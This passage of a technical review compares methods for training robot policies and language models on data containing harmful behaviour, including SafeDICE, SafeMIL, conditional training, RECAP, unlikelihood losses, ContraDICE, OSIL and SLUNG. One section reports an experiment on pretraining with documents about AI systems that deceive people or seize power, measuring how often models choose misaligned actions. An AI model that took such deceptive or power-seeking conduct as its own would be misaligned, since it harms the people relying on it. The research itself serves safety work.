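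Companies may find it easier to collect examples of what went wrong than examples they trust completely. SafeDICE starts from a few recordings labeled unsafe and many unlabeled ones. It treats the unlabeled data as a blend of two kinds of driver:

$$p_{\text{mixed}} = (1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{safe}} + \alpha\,p_{\text{unsafe}}$$

where α is the unsafe drivers' share. Rearranging gives the safe drivers' behavior, which nobody has labeled:

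$$p_{\text{safe}} = \frac{p_{\text{mixed}} - \alpha\,p_{\text{unsafe}}}{1-\alpha}$$

Suppose the labeled unsafe drivers make up 40% of all drivers, and at the yellow light they accelerate 75% of the time and brake 25% of the time. The safe drivers then accelerate at a rate of (0.30 − 0.4 × 0.75)/0.6 = 0 and brake at a rate of (0.70 − 0.4 × 0.25)/0.6 = 1. Dividing these rates by the mixed rates of 0.30 and 0.70 gives weights of 0 for accelerating and 1.43 for braking. Deleting the unsafe drivers' trips would have removed their braking examples, but this method gives those examples the same weight as the safe drivers' braking because the two look the same.

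In practice α is unknown, so Jang and colleagues use a classifier to estimate the ratio p_mixed/p_unsafe at each step and set α to the smallest value. In the example, the ratio is 2.8 for braking and 0.4 for accelerating, so α is correctly set to 0.4. This relies on unsafe drivers doing some things that safe drivers almost never do, so that the frequency of those things in the mixture can be used to estimate how many unsafe drivers it contains. If safe drivers do them occasionally, the estimate of α is too high and the method subtracts slightly too much, which is better than subtracting too little.

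Taking a minimum is the weak point because it depends on a single extreme value. If the classifier is 99% sure that one step came from the unsafe set, the estimated ratio for that step is about 0.01, and SafeDICE subtracts almost nothing. Still, choosing α this way worked better than the fixed values Jang and colleagues tried on a simulated walking robot.

The subtraction may produce a pattern of behavior that no driver could follow, such as arriving at a junction without having driven toward it. So the full SafeDICE method finds the closest pattern that some policy could produce, then uses the density ratio between that pattern and the mixed data as the weight in behavior cloning.

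Jang and colleagues built their test data by training two versions of each robot, one that obeyed a safety limit and one that ignored it. For the walking robot, they had 2,000 unlabeled recordings and only 10 labeled as unsafe. The robot broke the limit in 22% of runs when trained with plain cloning and in 11% with a variant of DWBC. With SafeDICE, it broke the limit in almost none and performed the task just as well. The gains were smaller for a four-legged robot, where violations fell from 38% to 24%, and for a cart balancing a pole, where they fell from 48% to 34%.

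SafeDICE assumes that behavior is either safe or unsafe. Jang and colleagues' data fits this assumption by design, but real driving may not, and they leave graded labels to future work. If every labeled recording ends in a crash, and a certain kind of moderate speeding never appears in those recordings, SafeDICE subtracts nothing for that speeding. Its weight would be 1/(1 − α), or 1.67 in the example, which is the highest weight the method can give. A down-weighting method would then have increased the influence of mildly harmful behavior.

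### SafeMIL and the choice of beta

*SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) starts from the same kind of data but learns a cost for each step, from 0 for harmless to 1 for risky, which allows for degrees of harm. Learning these costs is difficult because nobody has labeled the steps, and an unlabeled trajectory may be as unsafe as a labeled one, so comparing single trajectories would often mislead the training.

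Their solution is to compare groups, which they call bags:

1. Draw a bag of K trajectories from the unsafe set and another bag of K from the unlabeled set.
2. Add up the estimated cost of the steps in each trajectory, counting later steps slightly less, and average the totals within each bag.
3. Adjust the cost function so that the unsafe bag has the higher average, then repeat with new bags.

If a fraction p of the unlabeled trajectories are safe, the chance that a bag of K unlabeled trajectories contains at least one safe one is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p = 0.1, the chance is 10% for a single trajectory and 57% for a bag of 8. A bag of 128, the size Burnwal and colleagues used, is almost certain to contain one. An unlabeled bag's true average cost falls as its share of safe trajectories rises, and this average varies less by chance in a large bag.

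The learned cost then feeds into behavior cloning in one of two ways. A hard cutoff keeps only the trajectories whose total cost C is below some limit, which is filtering. The alternative keeps every trajectory and gives it the weight

$$w = \exp(-C/\beta)$$

where β sets how quickly influence falls as cost rises. For three trajectories with costs of 0.5, 1 and 3, the weights come out as follows:

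| Total cost | Weight at β = 2 | Share of total weight | Weight at β = 0.5 | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 48% | 0.37 | 73% |
| 1 | 0.61 | 38% | 0.14 | 27% |
| 3 | 0.22 | 14% | 0.002 | 0.5% |

At β = 2, the most harmful trajectory keeps a seventh of the influence, and at β = 0.5 it has practically none. At β = 0.1, the least harmful trajectory would have more than 99% of the weight. A small β therefore approaches an unusually strict form of filtering, because as β approaches 0, only the least harmful trajectories keep any weight.

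Burnwal and colleagues used a β of 0.5 and stretches of 5 or 10 steps. A five-step stretch in which every step has the maximum cost gets a weight of about 0.00005, so SafeMIL can nearly filter out behavior it rates as clearly unsafe.

They compared it with plain cloning, SafeDICE, a DWBC variant and a variant of T-REX, which learns a score by ranking unlabeled trajectories above unsafe ones. The table shows each policy's safety cost minus that of a reference policy with access to the true costs and rewards, so lower values are safer.

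| Task | Plain cloning | DWBC variant | SafeDICE | T-REX variant | SafeMIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, speed limit | 14.7 | 18.9 | 6.9 | 9.3 | 1.2 |
| Swimmer, speed limit | 89.8 | 118.4 | 142.6 | 60.4 | 10.2 |
| Ant, speed limit | 38.5 | 44.6 | 41.0 | 25.7 | 0.9 |
| Circling near a boundary | 83.4 | 84.7 | 65.4 | 4.8 | 39.2 |
| Reaching goals past hazards | 10.3 | 15.1 | 11.1 | 11.0 | 5.6 |
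| Pressing buttons past hazards | −10.7 | −15.4 | −11.1 | −15.1 | −10.3 |

SafeMIL was much safer on the three speed-limit tasks, with little loss of performance. It did much worse than the T-REX variant on circling and no better than plain cloning on the button task. Burnwal and colleagues summarize these results as a median 3.7-fold improvement over the best rival, but ratios of these numbers mean little because they depend on how close a method gets to the reference policy.

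The middle columns are less encouraging for down-weighting in general, because bad weights can be worse than none. The DWBC variant was less safe than plain cloning on five of the six tasks, and SafeDICE was less safe on three, although several of those gaps are within the noise. The weaker results may be partly because each task had only 200 unlabeled recordings, compared with 2,000 or more in SafeDICE's main tests.

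These experiments also leave the argument from degree mostly untested. Burnwal and colleagues built the data from the quarter of recordings with the lowest costs and the quarter with the highest, leaving out everything in between. They ran their main tests with the soft weight and report no comparison with the hard cutoff, so the results don't show whether keeping the bad trajectories helped. They also tried weighting each step by one minus its cost, instead of weighting whole stretches, and found similar results on the two tasks they checked.

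### Weighting text by its score

The standard weighted objective for language models is reward-weighted regression, described earlier. It multiplies each sentence's log-probability by exp(R/β), where R is minus the probability that the sentence is toxic. SafeMIL computes its weights with the same formula but uses a cost in place of the toxicity probability.

In the lookup-table case, the resulting model gives each text a probability proportional to

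$$p_{\text{people}}(x)\,\exp(R(x)/\beta)$$

This distribution also gives the best trade-off between a high average reward and staying close to human text, where β sets the penalty for moving away from that text. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, argues that training with this trade-off amounts to Bayesian inference, with human text as the prior and the reward as evidence about what people want.

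R is at least −1, so the weight is at least exp(−1/β), which is about a fifth at β = 0.62. If people respond to some opening with abuse 30% of the time, a model trained with this β would do so about 8% of the time, even with a perfect toxicity classifier. At β = 0.1, the weight of a certainly toxic sentence would be about 1/22,000. Developers who want abuse to be very rare therefore need a β so small that down-weighting is close to filtering. Korbak reports that conditional training gave better results than the other objectives tested, including this one.

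### Adding good examples instead

In a lookup table, only proportions matter, so counting every safe act five times has the same effect as counting every unsafe act one-fifth as much. A developer could therefore keep the harmful examples at full weight and add safe ones.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) compared this with filtering, focusing on text about AI. The web has many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or seize power, and a model that learns to predict such text might behave the same way when told that it is an AI assistant.

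The researchers compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens of text. The first was trained on ordinary data. For the second, they used a list of forbidden terms to flag about 9% of pretraining documents and replaced those with other text, which removed most discussion of AI. The last two were trained on ordinary data plus a small share (about 1%) of documents that language models wrote about AIs in high-stakes situations. The AIs misbehaved in one model's documents and behaved well in the other's.

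The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering a good and a bad action. For 2,671 of them, the researchers had generated training documents about similar situations, roughly 2,800 per question for each kind of behavior. They generated none for the other 1,503, the held-out questions. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action.

| Training data | Questions with matching documents | Held-out questions |
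|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misbehaving AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked far better than filtering. The effect was just as large on the held-out questions, which matter most because the training came close to teaching the model the answers to the others. But a model that guessed would choose the bad action 50% of the time, so the 45% rate for the model trained on ordinary data isn't strong evidence of a tendency to misbehave. That model could equally have been choosing almost at random.

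The effect also lasted through further training in following instructions and refusing harmful requests. With a prompt asking the model to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model with added good examples chose the bad action 9% of the time, against 34% for the ordinary model. Adding the documents only in the last 1% of pretraining worked nearly as well as adding them throughout (15.2% bad actions against 13.2%, without that prompt), so a developer could apply the method to an existing model. The method lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points, against about 1 point for filtering. Tice and colleagues had the resources for only one run per model, so they can't say how much of these differences is due to chance.

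The added documents probably didn't work by diluting the bad ones. If they had, removing the bad ones first should have helped further, but a model with both treatments did about as well as one with only the added documents. Proportions alone also don't explain why, after the further training, the model with added documents about misbehaving AIs behaved better than the ordinary one. More likely, the good documents taught the model something it hadn't seen before. Many of them describe an AI that considers the bad action and explains why it won't take it. The experiment is therefore good evidence for adding such documents, but weak evidence for down-weighting harmful ones.

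### Do the weights last?

The main technical objection to weighting is that it can have little lasting effect on a large network. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained image classifiers to distinguish cats from dogs, weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the networks favored the more heavily weighted class. After enough passes through the data, networks trained with very different class weights classified images in much the same way.

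Weights matter when a model has to make compromises, because they determine which mistakes cost more. A network that is large enough to get every training example right has no compromises to make. For an example that a network already classifies correctly, the weighted loss is approximately

$$w\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m + \ln(1/w))}$$

where m is the margin, a measure of how confidently the network gets the example right. Reducing the weight to 1/256 therefore has the same effect as adding 5.5 to the margin. That is a lot when margins are around 2. But on data that the network can fit perfectly, training keeps pushing all the margins up without limit, and eventually 5.5 is negligible.

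Deleting examples did have a lasting effect in the same experiments, which is a point in favor of filtering. Weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, preserved some of the example weights' influence by stopping the margins from growing forever. Batch normalization, a common way of rescaling a network's internal signals, also preserved some of it. Byrd and Lipton found this unsatisfying because the influence of harmful examples then depends on a setting unrelated to harm.

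Later work narrowed the objection. In *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) analyzed mathematically how weights affect the course of training and performance on new data. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) summarizes the findings for training that stops after a finite number of steps, where weights can still help or hurt, depending on how they change the margins and how well they correct the mismatch between the training data and the data the developer cares about.

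Behavior cloning also differs from classifying cats and dogs because people in nearly the same situation do different things. If 70 drivers brake and 30 accelerate at yellow lights that the network can't tell apart, no policy can fit every example, and the example weights keep their effect however long training lasts. The danger is that a large network could use irrelevant details, such as the shape of a cloud, to tell the 100 cases apart and memorize what each driver did.

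SafeMIL's results suggest that this isn't inevitable. Its weights still made a large difference after a million updates, which is more than a hundred passes through the data if each recording has about 1,000 steps. But the policy network was small and trained with weight decay, so the result may not hold for the much larger networks that now control robots and cars.

The objection is weakest for pretraining. A language model typically trains on most of its text only once or a few times, so it has little chance to memorize a typical page. It also cannot predict every next word, because most openings have many reasonable continuations. In their one experiment on text, Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned a language model to recognize paraphrases. The effect of the most extreme weights took over 100 passes to disappear, while that model is usually fine-tuned for three or four. Nobody in this line of work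 tested pretraining, but weights should keep most of their effect there, except perhaps on passages that appear thousands of times on the web.

A developer should worry about down-weighting when fine-tuning a large model for many passes on a few thousand examples. One remedy is to delete examples instead. For example, rather than giving harmful examples a weight of 0.2, the developer can delete a random four-fifths of them before training starts. The developer has to keep the same fifth for every pass, because drawing a new random fifth each time would eventually show the model every example.

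## The case for keeping harmful examples as labeled negatives

Advocates of labeled negatives argue that harmful examples show where the boundary between safe and unsafe behavior lies, and that filtering removes this information. Suppose every driver in a filtered dataset stays at least two seconds behind the car in front. A policy trained on this data will probably keep its distance too, but it can't learn from the data how close is too close. The lack of drivers following at 1.5 seconds could mean that this gap is dangerous or just that these drivers are relaxed. Adding a few recordings of drivers who followed at 0.8 seconds, labeled as unsafe, would place the boundary between 0.8 and 2 seconds.

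Supporters of labeled negatives also think down-weighting is the wrong response to behavior that a policy should never copy. In *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do*, Hoang, Mai and colleagues (2025) point out that weighting methods usually still imitate poor demonstrations, only less strongly. Their examples of behavior to avoid altogether are unsafe lane changes and wrong medical diagnoses.

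Korbak and colleagues make a similar case for language models. They argue that removing all undesirable text badly damages a model's abilities, because good text is already scarce. They add that less varied data can make a model less robust and amplify social biases. They would rather keep the undesirable text and steer the model away from imitating it.

A developer can keep harmful examples as labeled negatives by putting the label in the model's input, by using the label in the loss, or by including harmful text in the input without training the model to predict it.

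### A marker before every sentence

In conditional training, the label is a marker in the model's input that means good or bad, and the developer supplies the good marker to generate text. Korbak and colleagues added two tokens to the model's vocabulary as markers and put one in front of every sentence, based on how a classifier's score compared with a threshold.

Marking each sentence worked substantially better than marking whole documents. This makes sense for a page that contains both an insult and a polite reply. A single marker for the page teaches the model to associate both with that marker, while marking each sentence lets it learn how to reply politely to an insult and do so when the developer asks for good text.

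With this objective, the model learns to predict the markers as well as the words, so it could produce a bad marker halfway through an answer and then write text to match it. The developer therefore has to control the markers throughout the answer.

The same method works for other kinds of bad text. Korbak and colleagues also used it on sentences containing personal data and on lines of code that broke a style guide. They add that Google's PaLM 2 got good results on toxicity with markers on only a fraction of its pretraining data.

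Two markers can't show degrees of harm, since a mild insult and a death threat both get the "bad" marker. In 2023, Prabhumoye and colleagues at Nvidia tried richer labels, attaching either a toxicity score or a written instruction about toxicity to pretraining documents. Safety Pretraining, a 2025 project, also tagged harmful text. Developers can use labels in fine-tuning too.

### Labeled failures in robot training

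The best evidence that labeling examples can work better than weighting them comes from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes RECAP, a method for training robots to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. Much of the data comes from the robots' own attempts, including the failures.

People label each attempt as a success or a failure, but a failed attempt can contain minutes of good folding, so RECAP has to identify which actions were bad. It trains a second network to predict how many steps remain until the task is done, counting failure as a very large number. An action's advantage is the reduction in predicted steps remaining minus the number of steps the action took. If the prediction falls from 100 to 80 over an action that took 10 steps, the advantage is +10. If the robot instead drops the shirt during those 10 steps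 and the prediction rises to 130, the advantage is −40.

Actions with an advantage above a threshold get the text "Advantage: positive" in the policy's input, and the others get "Advantage: negative". When a person takes over the robot to correct a mistake, that person's actions always get the positive label. The policy learns to imitate every action, good or bad, given its label, and when deployed it always receives the positive label.

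Amin and colleagues considered weighting the actions instead. They rejected it because weighting methods discard or nearly discard much of the data, which makes them a kind of filtered imitation. To test this, they trained a policy to fold T-shirts and shorts on the same robot data as RECAP, using advantage-weighted regression, a relative of the reward-weighted method described earlier. The weighted policy had a reasonable success rate but was much slower and completed far fewer folds per hour. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, also did much worse than RECAP.

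This comparison covers only one task, and some of the gap may come from earlier training. RECAP's policy had already trained with advantage labels on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, while the weighted policy started from a model that had not been trained with those labels. But the result fits the Atari experiments in the first section, where conditioning did best when data was scarce, as it is for real robots folding shirts.

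Another experiment by Amin and colleagues is closer to removing a harmful habit. Their robot often folded a T-shirt with the collar facing down, and they wanted it facing up. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, with no new demonstrations or human corrections, the robot folded the shirt correctly 97% of the time. Labeled failures helped remove a specific unwanted behavior, though not a dangerous one.

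The company labeled the training data for its next model in more detail. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, labeled recordings with their speed and a quality score from 1 to 5, and people marked the stretches in which the robot made a mistake. The developer then prompts the trained model for high speed, top quality and no mistakes. Ai and colleagues say that without labels, a model trained on such mixed data would average good and bad ways of doing a task into something mediocre. They report that the low-quality data doesn't hurt performance when it is labeled.

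### Amplifying the difference between good and bad

A conditioned policy can also do something that a filtered policy can't do alone. Amin and colleagues leave out the label on some training examples at random, so the network also learns what people or robots do in general. The developer can then compare the network's predictions with and without the good label, and exaggerate the difference:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s) \propto \pi(a \mid s)\left(\frac{\pi(a \mid s, \text{good})}{\pi(a \mid s)}\right)^{\beta}$$

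At β = 1, this is ordinary conditioning. In the yellow-light example from the first section, the unsafe share was 30% without a label and 4.3% with the good label, the same as with filtering. At β = 2, the unsafe share falls to about 0.5% with the same data and the same imperfect classifier. This improvement depends on the flagged examples, because the network needs them to learn what people do in general. A developer who filtered the data would have to train a second policy on the unfiltered data to make the same comparison.

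The method also suppresses safe behavior that the classifier wrongly flags. Suppose it flags a safe but unusual maneuver half the time and ordinary braking 5% of the time. At β = 2, the maneuver's probability relative to braking falls to about 28% of its original level. Amin and colleagues warn that high values of β can also drive a robot toward extreme, aggressive motions. They mostly kept β at 1 and adjusted the threshold for a positive label instead.

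### Losses that push a policy away

A model trained with labels in the input can still produce bad behavior when given the bad marker. A developer who doesn't want that can change the loss so that training lowers the probability of harmful examples. The obvious way is to give them a negative weight, but then the loss can decrease without limit, as described in the first section. Unlikelihood training avoids this problem, and the gradients of the two losses show why.

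A language model computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Let p be the probability of a harmful token and z its logit. Differentiating this formula gives ∂p/∂z = p(1 − p). A weight of −1 on the log-likelihood means minimizing log p, and the derivative of this loss is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z}\log p = \frac{1}{p}\,p(1-p) = 1-p$$

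Unlikelihood means minimizing −log(1 − p), and its derivative is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z}\bigl[-\log(1-p)\bigr] = \frac{1}{1-p}\,p(1-p) = p$$

Each training step lowers the logit in proportion to the derivative, so these are the strengths of the push:

| Probability of the harmful token | Push from a negative weight | Push from unlikelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
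| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

A negative weight pushes hardest on harmful tokens that the model has already almost ruled out and barely affects those it is about to produce, which is the opposite of what is needed. The push also continues however unlikely a token becomes, and because all outputs depend on the same parameters, this can disturb everything else the model has learned. Unlikelihood training instead pushes hard on likely tokens, and the push fades as they become rare.

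Neither loss shows the model what to do instead. The unlikelihood loss raises the logits of the other tokens in proportion to the probabilities they already have, so if the second most likely word is also an insult, its logit rises the most.

With only two actions there is no such ambiguity, because avoiding one means taking the other. At the yellow light, unlikelihood training on an accelerating case has exactly the same effect as imitating a braking case. Unlikelihood therefore uses more of the information in the labels than deletion does, including the errors. Out of 100 cases, the classifier correctly flagged 27 unsafe ones, missed three, and wrongly flagged 3.5 braking cases, which unlikelihood turns into evidence for accelerating. Together with the three missed cases, these bring the unsafe share to 6.5%, compared with 4.3% if the flagged cases are simply deleted.

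Most words in an abusive sentence are harmless, which creates a further problem for text. Korbak and colleagues applied an unlikelihood loss to every token in a sentence that scored below their threshold. For a typical insult, this lowers the probability of "you" and "are" along with that of the insulting word.

### ContraDICE: moving away from bad behavior at a controlled strength

Hoang and colleagues apply the idea of pushing away to whole patterns of behavior. Let d be the frequencies with which a policy visits each situation and takes each action, and let d_G and d_B be the same frequencies for good and bad demonstrators. Their method, ContraDICE, looks for the policy that minimizes

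$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d \,\|\, d_G) - \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d \,\|\, d_B)$$

D_KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much one distribution differs from another and is zero when they match. The first term pulls the policy toward the good demonstrators, and the second pushes it away from the bad ones with strength α.

A loss with a push in it could run away again, but Hoang and colleagues prove that this one is safe for α up to 1. Written out, it is

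$$\sum_{s,a}\Bigl[(1-\alpha)\,d\log d \;-\; d\log d_G \;+\; \alpha\, d\log d_B\Bigr]$$

The last two terms are linear in d. The first curves upward when α is below 1, so the whole loss is convex and has no false minimum where training could get stuck. When α is above 1, the first term curves downward and this guarantee no longer holds.

For a moment, ignore the fact that a policy has to travel from one situation to the next. Setting the derivative to zero, with the frequencies in d adding up to 1, gives

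$$d \propto \left(\frac{d_G}{d_B^{\,\alpha}}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

Now divide every frequency by how often the same step occurs in the available training data, which here means the good recordings plus a large unlabeled set. The result is a weight for each recorded step:

$$w = \left(\frac{\text{good ratio}}{(\text{bad ratio})^{\alpha}}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

The ratios are the density ratios from the previous section, and Hoang and colleagues also estimate them with classifiers. Here are the weights for two steps:

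| Step | Good ratio | Bad ratio | Weight at α = 0 | Weight at α = 0.5 | Weight at α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical of good drivers | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 8 | 512 |
| Typical of bad drivers | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.004 |

Without the bad data (α = 0), the first step has twice the weight of the second, and at α = 0.5 it has 32 times the weight. At α = 0.8 the ratio is over 100,000, so a small error in either classifier could have a very large effect. Hoang and colleagues used values of α between 0.2 and 0.8, depending on the task.

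None of these weights is negative, so a loss designed to push the model away from bad behavior works as a weighting method, and the labeled negatives sharpen the weights. This makes the two camps' methods much more similar, at least for this kind of loss.

The full method restores the constraint that a policy can reach a situation only through the situations before it. ContraDICE uses the weights to train a function that scores each action, taking into account what follows it. It then trains the policy to imitate the recorded actions, giving each a weight that grows exponentially with its score.

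The tests covered nine tasks with simulated walking robots, robot hands and a robot arm in a kitchen. Each of the 18 datasets had one expert recording labeled good, 10 or 25 poor recordings labeled bad, and a large unlabeled set of mostly poor recordings with some expert ones mixed in. An expert scores around 100 on most tasks. These are averages over all 18 datasets:

| Method | Labeled data used | Average score |
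|---|---|---|
| Cloning the unlabeled set | None | 26.4 |
| SafeDICE | Bad | 19.5 |
| ReCOIL, the best rival | Good | 56.6 |
| ContraDICE at α = 0 | Good | 78.8 |
| ContraDICE | Good and bad | 94.1 |

The last two rows differ only in the bad data, so comparing them shows its effect. Adding it raised the score on all 18 datasets, though often by less than the spread between runs. The largest gain, from 34.5 to 92.1, came on a task in which a robot hand moves a ball.

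However, this was an easy setting for labeled negatives. They came from the same source as the poor recordings in the unlabeled set, so a few labels covered nearly everything the policy had to avoid. The poor recordings were also clumsy or random rather than dangerous.

Additional good examples could largely replace the bad ones. With one expert recording, ContraDICE needed about 10 bad recordings to reach its best performance, but with three to five expert recordings, it did about as well with none. Hoang and colleagues estimate that two to five bad recordings are worth one good recording. Bad recordings are therefore useful to a company with a lot of crash footage and few drivers it trusts, but they add little for a company that can easily record another expert.

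Tests by Hoang and colleagues also support filtering to some extent. ILID, a method that keeps only steps connected to good data, could beat ContraDICE at α = 0 on the walking tasks when it had enough expert recordings. Hoang and colleagues think their own method sometimes gives high weight to poor steps, and they suggest adding a filter to it.

### OSIL: charging the policy for expected harm

Weights can only change how much a policy copies each recorded action. They failed at the junction with broken signals because all four drivers went straight through, so there was no better action to copy. OSIL, by Burnwal and colleagues, instead penalizes the policy for the actions it would take itself.

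OSIL starts from the same kind of data as SafeMIL and also learns a cost for every step. Instead of comparing bags, it compares one short stretch of an unsafe recording with one short stretch of an unlabeled one. If the estimated costs add up to C_N for the unsafe stretch and C_U for the other, the model's probability that the unsafe stretch is the worse of the two is

$$\frac{e^{C_N}}{e^{C_N}+e^{C_U}}$$

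Training pushes this probability toward 1. Single comparisons can be misleading, which is why SafeMIL used bags, but unlabeled recordings are safer on average, so the errors mostly average out. A second loss trains the model to represent steps from the same stretch similarly. Removing this loss made the final policies less safe on most tasks.

OSIL then trains a function Q_c to estimate the total future cost of an action, so that speeding toward a junction counts as costly before anything bad has happened. Finally, the policy minimizes

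$$-\log \pi(a \mid s) + \lambda\, Q_c(s_0, \pi(s_0))$$

averaged over the data. The first term is plain behavior cloning on the unlabeled recordings. The second is the expected cost of the policy's own choice in a starting situation s₀. The penalty strength λ rises automatically when the policy's choices look costlier than the recorded ones, and falls when they look safer.

At the broken signals, this penalty could in principle make a car slow down even though no driver in the logs did. The penalty applies to any action the policy considers, and the cost model may have learned from other situations that entering a junction at speed is dangerous. But its estimate for slowing down at the broken signals could be wrong, because it would be extrapolating from those other situations.

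Burnwal and colleagues tested OSIL on the six simulated tasks they had used for SafeMIL, with 50 unsafe recordings for each. They reported that, on average, it was nearly 2.8 times as safe as the best competing method. That ratio is as fragile as the one for SafeMIL, because they again measured safety relative to a reference policy. OSIL came close to the reference policy's safety on both the speed-limit and the navigation tasks, without losing much performance.

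The runner-up was a ranking method like the T-REX variant, which uses its learned score as a weight in behavior cloning. This comparison is the closest thing to a test of penalties against weights, and the penalty method did better. But the two methods also learned their scores differently, and the comparison didn't include SafeMIL or a simple filter based on OSIL's own cost model. On the speed-limit tasks, OSIL performed almost as well with its learned costs as with the true costs.

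OSIL needs enough negative examples to cover the ways a task can go wrong. On a task that involved circling near a boundary, the researchers cut the unsafe set from 50 recordings to 20, 10 and then 5. Safety gradually worsened, but OSIL still outperformed the competing methods at every size.

In a harder test, the unsafe recordings showed robots that were both dangerous and bad at their task, and the unlabeled set contained the full range of behavior. None of the methods learned a safe policy. Burnwal and colleagues explain that a robot can fail at a task in endless ways, such as standing still, going in circles or heading in the wrong direction, and a small set of negatives can't cover them all. This weakens the argument about boundaries, because a model can learn a lot about following distance from one example of tailgating but nothing about running red lights.

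### Reading harmful text without imitating it

A web page might contain a racist insult and a reply that calls the insult unacceptable and explains why. A document filter removes both, so the model loses an example of how to respond to abuse. A developer could instead keep the whole page in the model's context and train the model to predict only the reply. To predict it well, the model has to learn something about the insult, but training never rewards it for producing one.

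Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) call this method SLUNG in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*. One version masks the loss on harmful tokens, the technique Rathi and Radford tried on medical text, and the other applies an unlikelihood loss to them. In both versions, the model reads all the tokens, and the ordinary loss applies to the harmless ones.

In a lookup table, masking would have exactly the same effect as filtering in the situations where people misbehave, because the harmful action gets zero weight either way. The two methods differ in the situations that come afterward, which filtering also removes if it deletes the whole record. When a driver speeds and then brakes for a child, for example, a developer can mask the speeding and still train on the braking.

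Wang and colleagues share Chen and colleagues' objection to conditional training, and add that people who download an open model's weights could manipulate the markers. Masking avoids this risk because it doesn't give the model a marker for bad examples.

To test SLUNG, they took OLMo 1B, a small open model whose pretraining data had already gone through a toxicity filter, and repeated roughly the last 4 billion tokens of its training. They replaced about 5% of that text with Reddit documents that had failed the filter. A classifier then scored each sentence in those documents:

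| Classifier's rating | Reddit tokens | Masked version | Unlikelihood version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not toxic | 97 million | Ordinary loss | Ordinary loss |
| Possibly toxic | 81 million | No loss | Ordinary loss |
| Definitely toxic | 34 million | No loss | Unlikelihood |

The two versions treat possibly toxic text differently because unlikelihood training on it made the model slightly worse. Wang and colleagues attribute this to false positives. If a harmless sentence is flagged by mistake, masking it only loses a training example, but unlikelihood training teaches the model to avoid it.

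The researchers measured how toxic each model's continuations of 2,000 prompts were, and how well a simple classifier could identify toxic comments from the model's internal activity. A model trained on the same Reddit text with the ordinary loss produced far more toxic output than any of the others. Models trained with either version of SLUNG avoided most of that increase, and the classifier separated toxic from harmless comments even better with their internal activity than with the ordinary model's. When the researchers varied the amount of toxic text from 20 million to 320 million tokens in a shorter run, the masked model recognized toxicity better as the amount increased. Its output also became more toxic, but much more slowly than with ordinary training.

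Unlikelihood training pushed down the words in toxic posts, but it apparently also made the model worse at predicting ordinary Reddit posts, as expected from the gradients above. On harmless Reddit posts that the models had never seen, perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, was 17.14 for the masked version and 17.91 for the unlikelihood version. The two versions were practically equal on the model's usual kind of training text.

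A second experiment gives a more precise picture, although it has nothing to do with harm. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on facts about invented authors and treated the authors' names as the forbidden tokens. They then asked questions about the authors:

| Training | Answers containing an author's name | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 3.5% |
| Ordinary loss on everything | 34.3% | 28.2% |
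| Names masked | 4.1% | 20.8% |
| Unlikelihood on names | 1.5% | 22.3% |

The untrained model used names so often because it copied them from the questions. Both versions of SLUNG nearly eliminated the names and kept about three-quarters of the correct answers.

Masking worked almost as well as unlikelihood, which is surprising because nothing in the masked loss penalizes names. This is probably because the answers also refer to the authors as "he" or "she". Training raises the probability of those pronouns wherever a sentence needs a subject, which leaves less probability for names. If this is right, masking works only when the data contains a harmless alternative for the same spot. When people nearly always respond to something with abuse, masking the abuse leaves the model with little to learn in its place.

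The names experiment also suggests that SLUNG is poorly suited to keeping harmful knowledge out of a model. The models couldn't name the authors but learned much else about them from the words around the names. A developer who masked the dangerous steps in a weapons manual and trained on the discussion of those steps could expect the model to learn about them in a similar way. Rathi and Radford saw this kind of learning as a drawback of masking, but it is the goal when the masked text is an insult. Recognizing insults doesn't help anyone build a weapon, and it lets a model respond to them sensibly.

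## What each treatment costs in capability

Two studies each compare several of the treatments on the same data. Korbak and colleagues trained small language models in 2023, and Seo and colleagues trained policies for simulated robots, simulated cars and one real robot in 2026. In both studies, some treatments reduced capability far more than others, but part of the difference comes from the experimental setup.

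### Five alternatives to plain pretraining

Korbak and colleagues compared plain pretraining with filtering, conditional training, unlikelihood and two kinds of weighting, reward-weighted regression and advantage-weighted regression. The second kind weights each token by how much better its sentence scores than the network predicted.

Each model had 124 million parameters and trained on 3.32 billion tokens. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the Moonshot model with reduced hacking ability, is more than 20,000 times larger. The study is old, but nobody seems to have tested all of these methods together since.

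The researchers studied three kinds of unwanted text: toxic language, personal information, and Python code that breaks the language's official style guide. A classifier scored toxicity, and other programs counted pieces of personal information or style violations per character. For filtering, the researchers discarded the worst documents and trained the model on the rest several times, until it had processed as many tokens as the other models. The filtered models therefore had less varied data.

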